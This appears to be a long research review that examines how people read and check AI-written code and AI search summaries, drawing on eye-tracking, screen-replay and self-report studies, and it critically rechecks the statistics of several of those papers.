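Twenty of the 21 students finished the program, including nine of the ten whom the researchers labelled as having difficulties. In the earlier study, which used the same problem, 11 of 31 students ran out of time, and all 11 knew they had not solved it. A teacher who saw only the new results would have thought nearly everyone was doing well. Completion times were a better sign of difficulty. The times in the paper average 22.7 minutes for students with difficulties and 12.0 for the others, though one student with no recorded difficulty needed more than 26.

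Prather and colleagues conclude that most of the students who struggled thought they understood more than they did, and call this an "illusion of competence". The clearest example is P7, who claimed to use ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver" and asked it for instructions without the full answer. ChatGPT gave six steps followed by a complete program. P7 read the first step, scrolled down and copied the code, then asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" P7's final program passed every test.

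The researchers did not test students' understanding afterwards, so they had to infer it from the contrast between what students did and what they said. Some comments don't fit the conclusion that students were unaware they didn't understand their programs. P17, who eventually pasted in ChatGPT's program, told the interviewer, "I really don't understand code at all". P8 said "I am a failure" partway through, although P8 later credited ChatGPT with validating ideas that it had supplied. Students with more difficulties also voiced more doubts about their ability. The recordings show that students could finish without understanding their programs, but it is uncertain how many were unaware of this.

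### Checking the numbers

The study's title refers to a gap between stronger and weaker students, and much of the evidence for it consists of correlations among 21 people. One of the printed results is impossible. The text reports a correlation of −0.48 between course grades and the older difficulties, with a p-value of 0.268. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two things were really unrelated, and researchers calculate it from

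t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

where *r* is the correlation and *n* is the number of people. Here *t* is about −2.39, which gives a p-value of about 0.028. To get 0.268, the correlation would have to be only about −0.25. The table in the same paper gives 0.02682, so the error is a misplaced decimal point.

Correcting it makes the result look stronger than it is, because the researchers ran many correlations. Their table lists 12 variables, which form 66 pairs. If none of the variables were related, about three pairs would still have p-values below 0.05. A strict correction for 66 tests would require a p-value below 0.0008. Three correlations meet that threshold, all involving the time a student took. The two correlations between grades and difficulties do not. Weaker students quite plausibly have more trouble with these tools, but this study provides little statistical support for that.

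The paper also reports that students with difficulties accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.5% for the rest. Recalculating from the students' individual rates gives 32.5% and 25.1%. The printed figures result from counting P1, the one student who failed to finish, among those without difficulties. The corrected gap of about seven points could be due to chance. The paper's table also swaps the labels Interruption and Progression used in the text for all seven students who received either one. The descriptions of the sessions fit the text.

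All the students came from one class of 27 taught by one of the researchers, who had encouraged them to install Copilot on the first day and had often discussed its mistakes in class. The students may have been better prepared for bad suggestions than most beginners, and less willing to criticise the tools in an interview.

### Telling developers where code came from

People may read code differently if they know that a model wrote it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs containing code from Copilot. The code had 12 bugs in all, which the researchers had induced by writing prompts that would make Copilot produce them. They told half the participants where the code came from and tracked everyone's eye movements and actions in the editor.

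Of the 14 people who had not been told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised a model wrote the code, even though Copilot was running in their editor. The true number may be higher, since some might not have wanted to admit they had missed it.

The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, and the other group fixed 44.6%. Informed participants also spent more time fixating (254 seconds per task versus 207) and reported more effort. This is consistent with closer reading, but everyone in this study knew they were looking for faults, unlike the beginners who were given a homework-style problem. The score counts only repaired bugs, so it would not show whether the warning also made people rewrite correct code.

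Many of the other differences are weak. Tang and colleagues describe p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 as "partially significant", but they compared more than 20 measures, so about two would fall below 0.10 by chance. One reported ratio may also be inverted. They conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the comments, which contained the prompts given to Copilot. But the ratio, given as time on code divided by time on comments, was higher in the informed group (0.233 versus 0.179), which would mean the opposite. These values would also mean that people spent at least four times as long on comments as on code. Both the values and the conclusion would make sense if the ratio were time on comments divided by time on code.

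In one task, Copilot had written the sample test's expected answer directly into the program, so the program appeared to work without calculating anything. These numbers confused one participant, who said in an interview that they "thought there would be some special meanings". Neither gaze nor the editor's log could have provided this explanation. A reader who assumes that code has a thoughtful author may look for an intention behind it and mistake an error for something they have failed to understand.

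### Replaying the session

In an interview after the task, P3, a student in Prather and colleagues' study, said of Copilot, "I didn't use it, I try not to", even though P3 had typed out some of its suggestions letter by letter. P3 may have intended to write the same code anyway, or may not have noticed where it came from. Participants who watch a replay of the task don't have to rely on memory alone.

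Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked 21 programmers in their own organisation to complete a short task with Copilot, without interruption. Within minutes of finishing, each programmer watched the screen recording. Software had cut it into clips wherever Copilot showed a suggestion or the programmer responded to one. For each clip, the programmer chose one of 12 labels for what they had been doing, such as "Writing New Code" or "Thinking/Verifying Suggestion", wrote their own label, or pressed "I don't know".

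According to these labels, programmers spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity. Another label, "Deferring Thought For Later", covered accepting code without fully checking it but planning to do so afterwards. A log would have recorded these suggestions as quick acceptances. Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had deferred, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. When Mozannar and colleagues included the checking done after acceptance, the average time spent verifying a deferred suggestion rose from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds.

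When participants put off checking a suggestion, they checked it immediately afterwards 53.2% of the time, so putting off a check does not always mean skipping it. The PhD students and postdocs in the City St George's study also put off checking.

The set of labels may have made people look more conscientious than they were. None of the 12 describes a programmer who pays attention to a suggestion, accepts it without checking and has no plan to return to it. Such a person might well have chosen "Deferring Thought For Later", since hardly anyone wrote their own label. Picking from a list is also closer to answering a leading question than to describing one's thoughts freely.

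Participants chose a label for 3,137 clips and pressed "I don't know" for 353. Two people whose videos were unclear accounted for 244 of the 353. The others nearly always chose a label, but they may not have remembered what they had been doing, because someone who has forgotten can still watch the clip and infer a plausible answer. The study did not compare the labels with a gaze record. It also did not measure whether the code people accepted was correct, so it can show when they put off checking but not whether they were misled.

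### How replayed accounts compare with gaze

Guan, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *The Validity of the Stimulated Retrospective Think-Aloud Method as Measured by Eye Tracking*, compared people's spoken accounts with their gaze, though the study did not involve AI. They tracked people's eyes during simple and complex computer tasks, then showed them a replay and had them describe what they had done. People mentioned things in the order they had looked at them, and rarely claimed to have attended to something they had not. Harder tasks did not make the accounts less accurate.

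This is reassuring if, as Russo and colleagues hold, invented thoughts are usually worse than omissions. Getting the order right is less impressive, because the replay runs in order and anyone talking along with it would tend to follow that order.

*Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking* reports that Guan and colleagues' participants left out 47% of the things they had looked at. When people struggled with a task, their accounts also became sparse and abstract, much as people thinking aloud tend to fall silent. Guan and colleagues suggest treating sparse, abstract accounts as signs of a problem. That would help to find users who are stuck, but it could miss users who believe something false and are working happily, because they may describe it at length.

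Direct questions can recover some of what people leave out. The awareness study showed participants the homepages of 20 websites for seven seconds each and then asked about two items on each page. In the first of its two experiments, items that people said they had definitely noticed had received an average of 2.3 fixations, compared with 0.9 for items they said they had not noticed. The answers therefore reflected where people had looked, but people had sometimes looked at items they said they had not noticed.

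The researchers also put the same questions to people without tracking their eyes, and their answers were much like those of the people who were tracked. Eye tracking did not seem to make people noticeably more cautious in what they claimed, though with 20 people in each group, the comparison could have missed a small effect.

Replaying a person's gaze as well as the screen might prompt more memories. *Gaze Path Stimulation in Retrospective Think-Aloud* reports that people made more comments, including more informative ones, when they watched their own gaze afterwards than when they thought aloud during the task. But that comparison changed both the timing and the prompt, so the improvement could have come from waiting until the task was over. *Eye Tracking in Retrospective Think-Aloud Usability Testing* cites research both for and against a benefit from gaze replay. *Enhancing Retrospective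 Think-Aloud Protocols with Eye-Gaze Data* (Paikrao, Nath and colleagues, 2025) directly compared replays with and without gaze, but with only one participant.

For a student like P21, it would work best to record thinking aloud during the task and ask questions over a replay afterwards. The researcher could stop the replay where the student accepted the five variables and ask an open question such as "What were you thinking here?" Whatever the student answered, the gaze record would show whether they had looked back at the instructions.

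### When an agent writes the code

In these studies, Copilot mostly suggested code for the programmer to accept piece by piece. Newer coding agents take a request, edit several files and run the tests themselves, so people have more to check and fewer natural points to check it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing an agent's work.

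Programmers can be wrong about how AI tools affect their productivity. In a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial and reports a new study, in which students programmed with and without AI while sensors recorded brain activity, gaze, sweating and heart rate. When the students used AI, one brain-wave measure suggested lower engagement during the first task and blinking suggested it during the second, but neither signal shows what, if anything, the students misunderstood.

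Two recent studies measured understanding, which Prather and colleagues did not. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people working with and without coding agents. The agents made people's first piece of work more accurate but harmed their understanding of the code, and did not help them extend it accurately. Among those who used agents, beginners submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. People still preferred having the agents. These results fit what Prather and colleagues suspected about their students.

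Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, combined prompts, screen recordings and later explanations from ten experienced developers adding features to an unfamiliar program. They graded each explanation against the code the developer submitted, because a person can describe how a feature ought to work without knowing how their own version does. Test results matched understanding for eight developers. Of the remaining two, one passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and the other passed few but explained it well.

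In this small sample, the groups of developers who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves, so a log of their prompts alone would have made them look careful. Qiao and colleagues do not try to establish which behavior came first or whether one caused the other. They collected explanations only at the end, so they cannot identify when a developer stopped understanding the program.

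Large collections of logs have a similar limit. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final version. People may have deleted the rest because they noticed mistakes or changed their plans, and some of what they kept may have been wrong.

In *GazeCopilot*, Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025) used gaze to prevent misunderstanding rather than to find it afterwards. While 25 developers read messy code, software measured their eye movements and pupils. When the measurements passed set thresholds, the software prompted Copilot to improve the code, adding that the reader seemed to be having difficulty. Participants understood the resulting code better than code Copilot rewrote from their own prompts or from a fixed prompt listing every sign of difficulty. However, the system responds only to signs of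 difficulty, so it may miss someone who confidently misreads the code.

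## Where people look when an AI summary tops the search results

A reader who is confidently wrong may show no sign of difficulty, but an eye tracker can still record whether they looked at the text that would have corrected them. Search pages are a convenient place to study this because a link a few centimetres below a wrong AI summary may contradict it. Since 2024, Google has placed AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links on many of its results pages.

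Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, recorded where 36 people looked on imitation Google results pages, each with an AI summary above ten links. The participants were mostly young, and 26 had a master's degree or doctorate. They came to a laboratory at RMIT University in Melbourne in November and December 2025, and each did the same ten search tasks in random order. Each task began with a short story, such as one about a regular donor to charity who wants to know how much the average American gives each year. Participants then clicked on a ready-made query to see the results page. They could open the links and take as long as they liked, but they could not change the query.

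The table shows how long participants fixated on each part of the page. Each link includes its snippet, the short extract that Google prints under it.

| | AI summary | First link | All ten links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation time per page | 27.3 seconds | about 4 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Share of fixation time on the page | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Fixation time per word | 170 milliseconds | 99.5 milliseconds | 34 milliseconds |

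Longer passages take longer to read, so the researchers divided the total time people spent on each passage by its number of words. The ten links had 2.8 times as many words as the summary, but people spent only about half as long on them, so they spent five times as long per word on the summary. People spent more than six times as long on the summary as on the first link, but only 1.7 times as long per word, because the summary was much longer.

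Time per word also roughly shows how thoroughly people read. Fixations averaged 232 milliseconds, so 170 milliseconds per word is about three fixations for every four words. A reader's eye normally moves slightly more than a word at a time, so this is about what we would expect if people read the summary once from start to finish. The links got one fixation for every seven words, which is skimming. But people varied widely, and some probably read the summary twice while others skipped most of it.

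The figures for individual links are harder to interpret. The lowest is 35.9 milliseconds per word, for the seventh link, yet the average for all ten is 34.0, and an average cannot be lower than every figure in it. The individual figures probably leave out people who never looked at that link. Only 25 of the 36 participants contribute to the figure for the tenth link. Time per word also appears to rise from the seventh link to the ninth, but this may reflect the habits of the people who read that far.

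### Interest or position?

Over the ten tasks, participants spent four times as long fixating on the part of the page visible without scrolling (above the fold) as on the part below it (340 seconds against 82), even though the area above the fold was only 44% of the page. Fixations were equally long in both areas, so people made more of them above the fold.

The summary was always at the top, so its position could explain much of the attention it received. Allawati and colleagues suspect that people were also interested in the content, because a 2010 study found that people looked more at the first search result than at adverts above it. That comparison is weak, since people have had years to learn to ignore adverts. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* by moving the summary. Among 2,004 people, summaries at the top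 of the page shifted opinions more than summaries in the middle. Position therefore seems to affect people's opinions, but we still don't know how much of the gaze on the RMIT pages was due to position.

People also concentrated on the top of the page when the answer there was an ordinary passage of text. Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) found in *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* that the first link received 31% of fixation time on pages with links alone and 20% on pages topped by a useful answer. In the study of AI summaries, the first link received 9%, but the two studies used different pages and participants, so the further drop may have nothing to do with AI.

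Wu and colleagues also varied the quality of the answer. People spent 9.5 seconds on useful answers and 6.5 on useless ones, which were on the right topic but did not answer the question. We shouldn't expect a similar drop for false answers, because a reader can see that a passage about Medicare phone scams doesn't explain the difference between Medicare and Medicaid, but can't tell just by looking that a figure for the average donation is wrong.

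### When attention and stated trust differ

At the end of the RMIT study, 33 participants wrote about which part of the page they trusted. Fifteen trusted the links more, 12 trusted the summary more, and six gave mixed answers or saw no difference. The split of 15 to 12 is too close to show a preference. When asked which was more useful, 15 chose the summary and 12 chose the links.

The paper does not compare the gaze of people who gave different answers about trust, so it does not show that people looked most at what they trusted least. The 15 who preferred the links may also have been the ones who read them.

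A person could distrust the summary and still spend longest on it, since people may read something closely because they doubt it or because it is short and clear. Long looks don't always mean the same thing. In the RMIT study, people spent longer on the links when they rated the results as less relevant (a correlation of −0.33), perhaps because they were still looking for something useful, whereas Wu and colleagues' participants spent longer on useful answers.

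Distrust also doesn't stop people from using a summary. One participant who trusted the links more still wrote that the AI Overview helped "for a quick search and introduction to the topic". Many people in Wardle and colleagues' study did the same. People who say they distrust AI summaries, but read them first and skim everything else, can still easily pick up a false belief.

Participants may also have answered the questions about trust differently on real Google pages. Four people were concerned that the summary didn't cite its sources. Google's original summaries linked to their sources, but the researchers had removed the links because they were hard to combine with the eye-tracking equipment. Li and Aral found that such links make people trust AI search answers more, so keeping them might have led some participants to trust the summary more.

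Eight participants mentioned the need to check AI summaries. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US, and many reported checking, for example by comparing an answer with other online resources. But *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed people's actual browsing and found that they clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits.

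Both findings could be true, because people can check a summary against the ordinary links, or judge a source by its name without opening it. He and Liu (2025) tested four ways of displaying sources on 394 people. The more visible designs led people to hover over sources much more often, but people still rarely clicked on them. An eye tracker could record someone glancing at a source's name, but only if the name is on the page.

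### How precisely a tracker can place the gaze

Eye trackers make two kinds of error. Accuracy is how far the recorded position is from the true one on average, and precision is how much the recorded position jitters while the eye is still. Both are measured as angles at the eye. Allawati and colleagues required an accuracy of 0.5 to 0.8 degrees and a precision of 0.15 to 0.3 degrees. Participants sat 65 cm from the screen, so the size of the error on the screen is

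error = 65 cm × tan(angle)

For accuracy, this gives 0.6 to 0.9 cm, and for precision 0.2 to 0.3 cm.

*Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another eye-tracking study, used a 27-inch screen 1,920 pixels wide. On that screen, an error of 0.6 to 0.9 cm is about 18 to 29 pixels. If lines of text are 24 pixels apart and letters average 8 pixels wide, the recorded position could be two to four letters to one side, or on the wrong line. If Daniel reads "no charge on Sundays" in a summary about Mill Street, the recording can't reliably show whether he looked at "no" or "charge", and it may place his gaze on the sentence below.

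An error of this size matters much less for a summary or a link with its snippet, because each covers several lines. Some fixations near a border will be assigned to the wrong area, but they could not produce a gap as large as the one between 27.3 and 14.8 seconds. The record is therefore precise enough for claims about regions of the page, but often not for claims about single words.

Collecting more data reduces the effect of jitter, but it doesn't correct a steady offset, because every fixation shifts in the same direction. Researchers can put an important sentence on its own line, with at least a centimetre of space around it. They can also check the offset during the session. The RMIT participants looked at a cross between pages, which the researchers used to synchronise their recordings. Because the cross was in a known place, it could also show how far the recorded gaze had drifted.

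Some people's eyes are difficult to track. Wu and colleagues tested 40 people but could use data from only 30, because the eye tracker failed to calibrate for the other ten. If those people also read differently, perhaps because of poor eyesight, the results will not represent them.

### Adding a planted error

The RMIT study cannot show whether a summary misled anyone. The researchers did not plant errors or score what participants believed afterwards, and the paper does not report whether the summaries were correct.

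Waiting for natural errors would be slow. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes a test by Oumi of 4,326 Google searches, in which the answers were 85% accurate with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. Google disputes the results, saying some of the benchmark's own answers were wrong. If 91% is about right, ten pages would contain only about one wrong summary on average.

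In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) planted errors but didn't use an eye tracker. They asked each of 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group searched with ordinary links. Another also saw a summary from an AI that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer.

| | Links only | Links and a wrong summary |
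|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% |

The 22.7-point drop has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. People who saw the wrong summary were about as confident as those who did not.

The click record can't show at what point people were misled. About a third of the people shown the wrong summary opened no results, but they may have read the snippets. One participant reported seeing that most websites agreed, "without having to click". An eye tracker could distinguish people who read a snippet contradicting the summary from people who never looked below the summary.

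Sun and colleagues had 54 people judge whether claims were true, with the relevant evidence shown on the same screen. Wrong AI advice did not make them less accurate (82% correct, against 78% with no advice), though it made them more confident. People may be able to resist a wrong answer when the evidence is in front of them, and Bink and colleagues' participants often failed to reach the evidence. The tasks were very different, though, so this is only a guess.

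To test it, researchers could add a condition to the RMIT study. On the charity page, the summary would give a false figure for the average donation, and the snippet under one link would give the correct one. A comparison group would see the correct figure in both places. Everyone would then say what they thought the average donation was. Here is how one might read the main combinations of gaze and answer:

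| Looked at the false figure | Looked at the correct figure | Answer given | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | False | They never saw the correction, so the failure was in checking |
| Yes | Yes | False | They preferred the summary, or did not take in the snippet |
| Yes | Yes, then returned to the summary | Correct | They noticed the conflict and settled it |
| Yes | No | Correct | They already knew the answer, or doubted the summary and guessed well |
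| No | No | False | They already believed it, or the tracker missed a look |

In the second row, gaze alone cannot decide between the explanations, so a researcher would have to ask, ideally over a replay.

As with people who open sources, those who read further down the page may simply be more careful. Researchers could control for this by putting the correct figure under the first link for a random half of the participants and under the eighth link for the rest. If more people in the second group believed the false figure, the position of the correct one would be responsible.

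The type of question may matter too. When the RMIT tasks only required people to find a fact, they spent 32.9 seconds on the summary and 13.5 on the links. When the tasks required them to understand something, the gap was smaller (25.9 seconds against 18.5) and could have been due to chance. People may therefore be less likely to see a correction to an error in a simple fact than to an error in an explanation, although there were unequal numbers of the two types of task.

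The interviewer should probably stay out of the room until participants finish searching. In Allawati and colleagues' pilot sessions, participants took longer on the tasks when the researcher stayed with them. In the main study, the researcher left before the tasks began, and participants could call for help through a microphone.

Only seven people took part in the pilots, and the paper does not report how much longer they took or what they did with the extra time. They may just have been nervous. But if they spent it reading the links, being watched would make participants more likely to find the correct figure, and the experiment would underestimate how often people are misled. Leaving the room removes only part of the pressure, because participants still know a device is recording their eyes.

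## Whether eye movements show that a reader noticed an error

An eye tracker can show that someone looked at a false sentence, but not that they noticed anything wrong with it. Researchers who infer thoughts from gaze usually assume that a reader's eyes stay on a word for as long as the mind is processing it. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter set out this "eye-mind assumption" in *A theory of reading* (1980). They also assumed that readers try to interpret each word as soon as they reach it, even if this means sometimes guessing wrong. If both assumptions were exactly right, the time spent on a word would measure how much work the reader did on it.

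*Eye Movements in Reading*, a set of notes on a University of Pittsburgh website, places the eye-mind assumption at one end of a range of theories. At the other end is the theory that readers set a general pace to suit the difficulty of the text, and their eyes keep to it whatever word they are on. The evidence suggests that the truth is somewhere in between.

### Long looks and missing looks

Researchers commonly infer from gaze that a long look means difficulty, and that someone who did not look at a piece of information did not use it. Suppose the model wrongly tells Daniel that parking charges apply every day, and his eyes rest on "every day" for a full second. He may doubt the claim because he remembers paying nothing on a Sunday, or he may be wondering whether he has enough coins. The second inference is safer, because if his eyes never reach the sentence, he can hardly have believed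 or doubted it.

*Perceiving Words During Reading* reports an experiment in which college students read short texts on a screen while a computer kept swapping certain words, from one fixation to the next, for others that differed by two letters. The students read on as normal unless they looked at the word again later, so they had evidently not identified it before looking straight at it. These words were hard to guess from the rest of the text. Many of the details that language models get wrong, such as dates, doses and prices, are also hard to guess, so a reader who never fixated one of them probably did not read it.

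Readers take in many short or predictable words, such as "no", through peripheral vision without fixating them. Trackers can also place a person's gaze on the wrong line. A lack of recorded fixations is therefore much stronger evidence that someone didn't read a whole sentence or paragraph than that they didn't read a single word.

A reader can look straight at a word without noticing it. In *Information Utilization During Fixations*, the text briefly disappeared while students were looking at it and came back with one word changed, and they were often unaware of the change.

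Readers also differ in how long they look at text. *Eye fixations predict reading comprehension* (1990) compared highly skilled and less skilled readers at a university and found that the duration of their fixations predicted their comprehension. A long look at a false sentence may only mean that the person reads slowly, so researchers should compare it with how long the same person looks at true sentences.

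### Gaze on false claims

In *Eyes Show the Way*, Maharaj, Saxena and colleagues (2023) recorded people's gaze as they read text that contained known errors. Five people aged 21 to 25 each read 500 claims, averaging 13 words, alongside passages averaging 92 words, and pressed one of two keys to indicate whether each claim was faithful to its passage. The claims came from an existing dataset, whose builders had made false claims by altering sentences from the passages, for instance by swapping a name or adding a negation. Maharaj and colleagues call these false claims hallucinations, the usual term for false statements that a language model invents.

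The readers first memorised the claim, or just its names and numbers. They then scanned the passage for a sentence with similar wording and read that sentence closely. On average, 78% of the fixation on a passage fell on one or two sentences.

There is much less evidence about the false words. Maharaj and colleagues show a heat map of one example, in which gaze is denser on "remains are discovered", the words responsible for the error. They do not give average looking times for false and true words, or test whether the two differ.

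The readers also missed some errors. One accepted a claim about the "Marriage Protection Act" although the passage referred to the Defense of Marriage Act. The paper does not compare how long readers looked at the errors they caught with how long they looked at the ones they missed. If they looked equally long at both, a long look would not be a sign of noticing. This comparison would be very useful, and other researchers could make it because the recordings are public.

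The team used the recordings to help build a program that detects false claims. The program learned to predict which words a person would look at longest, and gave those words more weight when judging a claim. It does not track a live reader's eyes, so even a perfect score would not show that you can tell from someone's gaze whether they have noticed an error.

Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on true and false claims, was 87.1% with the gaze data and 86.4% without. The test set contained only 62 false claims, so catching one more of them would add

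100 ÷ 62 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The gain from gaze data was slightly smaller than that and not statistically significant. SummaC-Conv, an existing program that used no gaze data, scored 89.5%. Maharaj and colleagues conclude that their gaze-driven model performs better, but these figures do not show that gaze was the reason.

An even bigger limitation is that these readers were judging the text. Their instructions described the task as searching and matching, and they warmed up by counting the letter F in a passage, which was meant to make them read carefully. They knew that any claim might be false, and they had the evidence in front of them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine has no particular reason to suspect the reply and no source text to compare it with. They may read past a false word that one of these five readers would have stopped to check.

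### Gaze on better and worse answers

Two studies tested whether gaze reflects the overall quality of a model's answer. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people with at least a master's degree each read 30 pairs of answers and chose the better one in each pair. They could skip questions they did not know enough about. Other people had already ranked the answers, which came from a public collection, and the analysis used those rankings instead of the readers' own choices.

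Readers spent slightly longer per word on the answers that the earlier raters had rejected. The average difference within a pair was a fifth of the standard deviation of those differences (*d* = 0.20). If the differences followed a bell curve, readers would spend longer per word on the rejected answer in about 58% of pairs, against 50% by chance. Spending longer per word on one of two answers is therefore very weak evidence that it is the worse one.

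Some of the difference probably came from the wording. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also ran the answers through software that predicts reading times from text alone. It too predicted longer times for the rejected answers, although the difference in total reading time was smaller (*d* = 0.12).

Readers never looked directly at about half of the words, yet they could still choose between the answers. This is another reason not to conclude much when a reader doesn't look directly at a particular word.

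*Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 38 students as they read 39 short texts written by language models. Each student read 15 pairs and rated which text they preferred. On texts that had scored higher on a public benchmark, the students made more backward eye movements and spent more viewing time per pixel, but less total fixation time.

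This partly conflicts with Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' results, in which the better answers received fewer fixations and less time per word. It also does not fit the usual view that backward eye movements signal trouble. Readers may go back to a passage because it is interesting. Longer texts also give them more to go back to, and He and colleagues counted backward movements without adjusting for length. But longer texts should also have increased total fixation time, which was lower instead.

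The count of backward movements may be unreliable. Backward movements averaged 48 of the 109 eye movements per text (44%), whereas Rayner gives 10 to 15% for skilled readers. The students were reading in a second language and comparing texts, which would make them look back more. Their eye tracker took only 60 measurements a second, so it may also have recorded some noise as movement.

He and colleagues predicted that people would spend less time per pixel on better texts. They found that people spent more, but reported that the prediction was supported, which illustrates how easily an explanation can fit either result.

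Together, the three gaze measures accounted for about 10% of the variation in scores. When readers had a strong preference, a program that used only the text picked the one they preferred 60.1% of the time, and adding gaze raised this to 63.9% at best. With only 39 texts, this small improvement may not hold for other texts.

Neither study shows how people look at errors. If a false answer is well written and easy to read, a reader's eyes could move over it exactly as they would over a correct one.

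### When rereading means checking

A system that infers readers' thoughts from their gaze gives a more direct test, because researchers can ask the readers whether the inferences were correct. In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that used smart glasses to track a person's eyes as they read. Every half-second, a language model received an image of the scene with a red dot where the person was looking, and recorded the word or object under the dot. When the person finished reading, the model checked this record for signs of difficulty, and a voice assistant offered help based on the model's analysis.

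The study's results cover 36 people. Each read one passage about inflation and one about plate tectonics, and used the gaze-aware assistant after one and a text-only assistant after the other. The text-only assistant received similar instructions to look for likely difficulties, but had only the passage to infer them from.

| Measure | Gaze-aware assistant | Text-only assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts from the passage | 96.3% | 88.9% |
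| Definitions of terms | 83.3% | 77.8% |
| Questions testing deeper understanding | 51.9% | 49.1% |
| Rated accuracy of the analysis, out of 7 | 5.50 | 4.31 |

Only the differences in recall and rated accuracy were statistically significant. Each passage had three recall questions, so each assistant's score comes from 108 answers. The 7.4-point gap is eight more correct answers across the whole group. The gaze data seem to have helped the assistant choose what to go over, but there is little sign that people understood the subject better.

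The accuracy ratings measure whether the analysis felt right to readers, who can be too generous. One participant wondered whether the assistant was listing things at random, but trusted it because it was more specific than the other assistant. When participants later saw both kinds of analysis of a third passage, 23 preferred the one based on gaze and 13 the one based on text alone, a split that could easily be due to chance.

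In interviews, five people said the assistant had treated their rereading as a sign of struggle when they were confirming something or connecting ideas. One said the parts they had reread "were the parts I understood the best". Another had been comparing two terms to see how they were related, but the assistant offered to define each one. One participant skimmed a section because they already knew the subject, and the assistant responded as if they needed more help. The assistant could also miss real confusion. One reader had not understood how the plates relate to the asthenosphere, the layer beneath them, and doubted that eye tracking could ever detect that.

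Five of the 36 people brought up mistakes themselves in a five-minute interview, so this is not an error rate, and the true number of misreadings may be much higher. Danry and colleagues suggest that their instructions, which told the model to look for difficulties, may have led it to find too many. They conclude that gaze is a probabilistic cue to what a reader needs, not direct evidence of it.

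Someone who rereads a false sentence because they doubt it might seem confused and be given an explanation of it. This could do harm, because Kim and colleagues found that explanations make people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

The table lists some gaze patterns that researchers might see around a false sentence, with possible reasons for each.

| Gaze pattern | What may be going on | What would help to tell |
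|---|---|---|
| One long look at the sentence | The reader doubts it, or finds the wording difficult | Show other readers a true version with the same wording |
| Rereading the sentence | The reader is confused, or is checking it against something they know | Replay the moment and ask what they were thinking |
| Looking back and forth between two sentences | The reader has noticed a contradiction, or is working out how two ideas are related | Ask afterwards whether the two sentences agree |
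| Skimming | The reader already knows the subject, or trusts the answer | Test their knowledge some days before |
| Reading at a normal pace | The reader believes it, or is thinking about something else | Ask them later what the text claimed and whether it is true |

If readers look longer at a false version of a sentence than other readers do at an equally difficult true version, the error is probably the reason. This comparison works for groups, but it cannot show which individuals noticed the error, because some readers of the true version will also have looked at it for a long time.

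Asking readers whether two sentences agree may alert them to a contradiction, so the question should come after their final answer. Some readers will have forgotten what they noticed by then.

### Do people look differently when they know they are being tracked?

In a 2011 experiment by Risko and Kingstone, people wearing an eye tracker mostly avoided looking at a swimsuit calendar on the wall. People without a tracker looked at it, and so did people who believed their tracker was off. Knowing they were being recorded therefore seems to have mattered more than wearing the device.

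*Wearable computing* (Nasiopoulos, Risko and colleagues, 2014) examines how long the effect lasts. The 82 participants spent five minutes searching a building for coloured squares, then did a six-minute computer task in an office with a similar calendar. Each then waited there alone for a minute while a hidden camera recorded whether they looked at the calendar.

| When people wore the tracker | Looked at the calendar |
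|---|---|
| Never | 85% |
| From just before the computer task | 45% |
| From the start | 80% |
| From the start, with a recalibration just before the computer task | 45% |

People who had worn the tracker from the start behaved much like those who never wore one. But recalibrating it reminded people that it was recording them and restored the full effect. Nasiopoulos and colleagues conclude that people still care about the tracker but stop thinking about it.

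They write that the effect disappears in under ten minutes, but the two tasks add up to 11 minutes. People who put the tracker on just before the computer task had worn it for at least six minutes, and most still avoided the calendar. The early search may also have helped the effect fade by giving people something absorbing to do while they got used to the tracker. The size of the effect is uncertain because, with about 20 people per group, the 40-point gap between the first two rows has a margin of error of about 27 points.

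The effect can last longer. Wong and Stephen (2019), in *Eye tracker as an implied social presence*, secretly tracked the eyes of 63 students in Malaysia as they watched short videos. The researchers told half the students that two dummy cameras on top of the screen were recording their eyes, and told the rest that the cameras were off. Students who believed they were being tracked spent less time looking at people's bodies and at women's eyes. These differences did not noticeably fade during a session of about 30 minutes, perhaps because the cameras were in plain view with their lights on.

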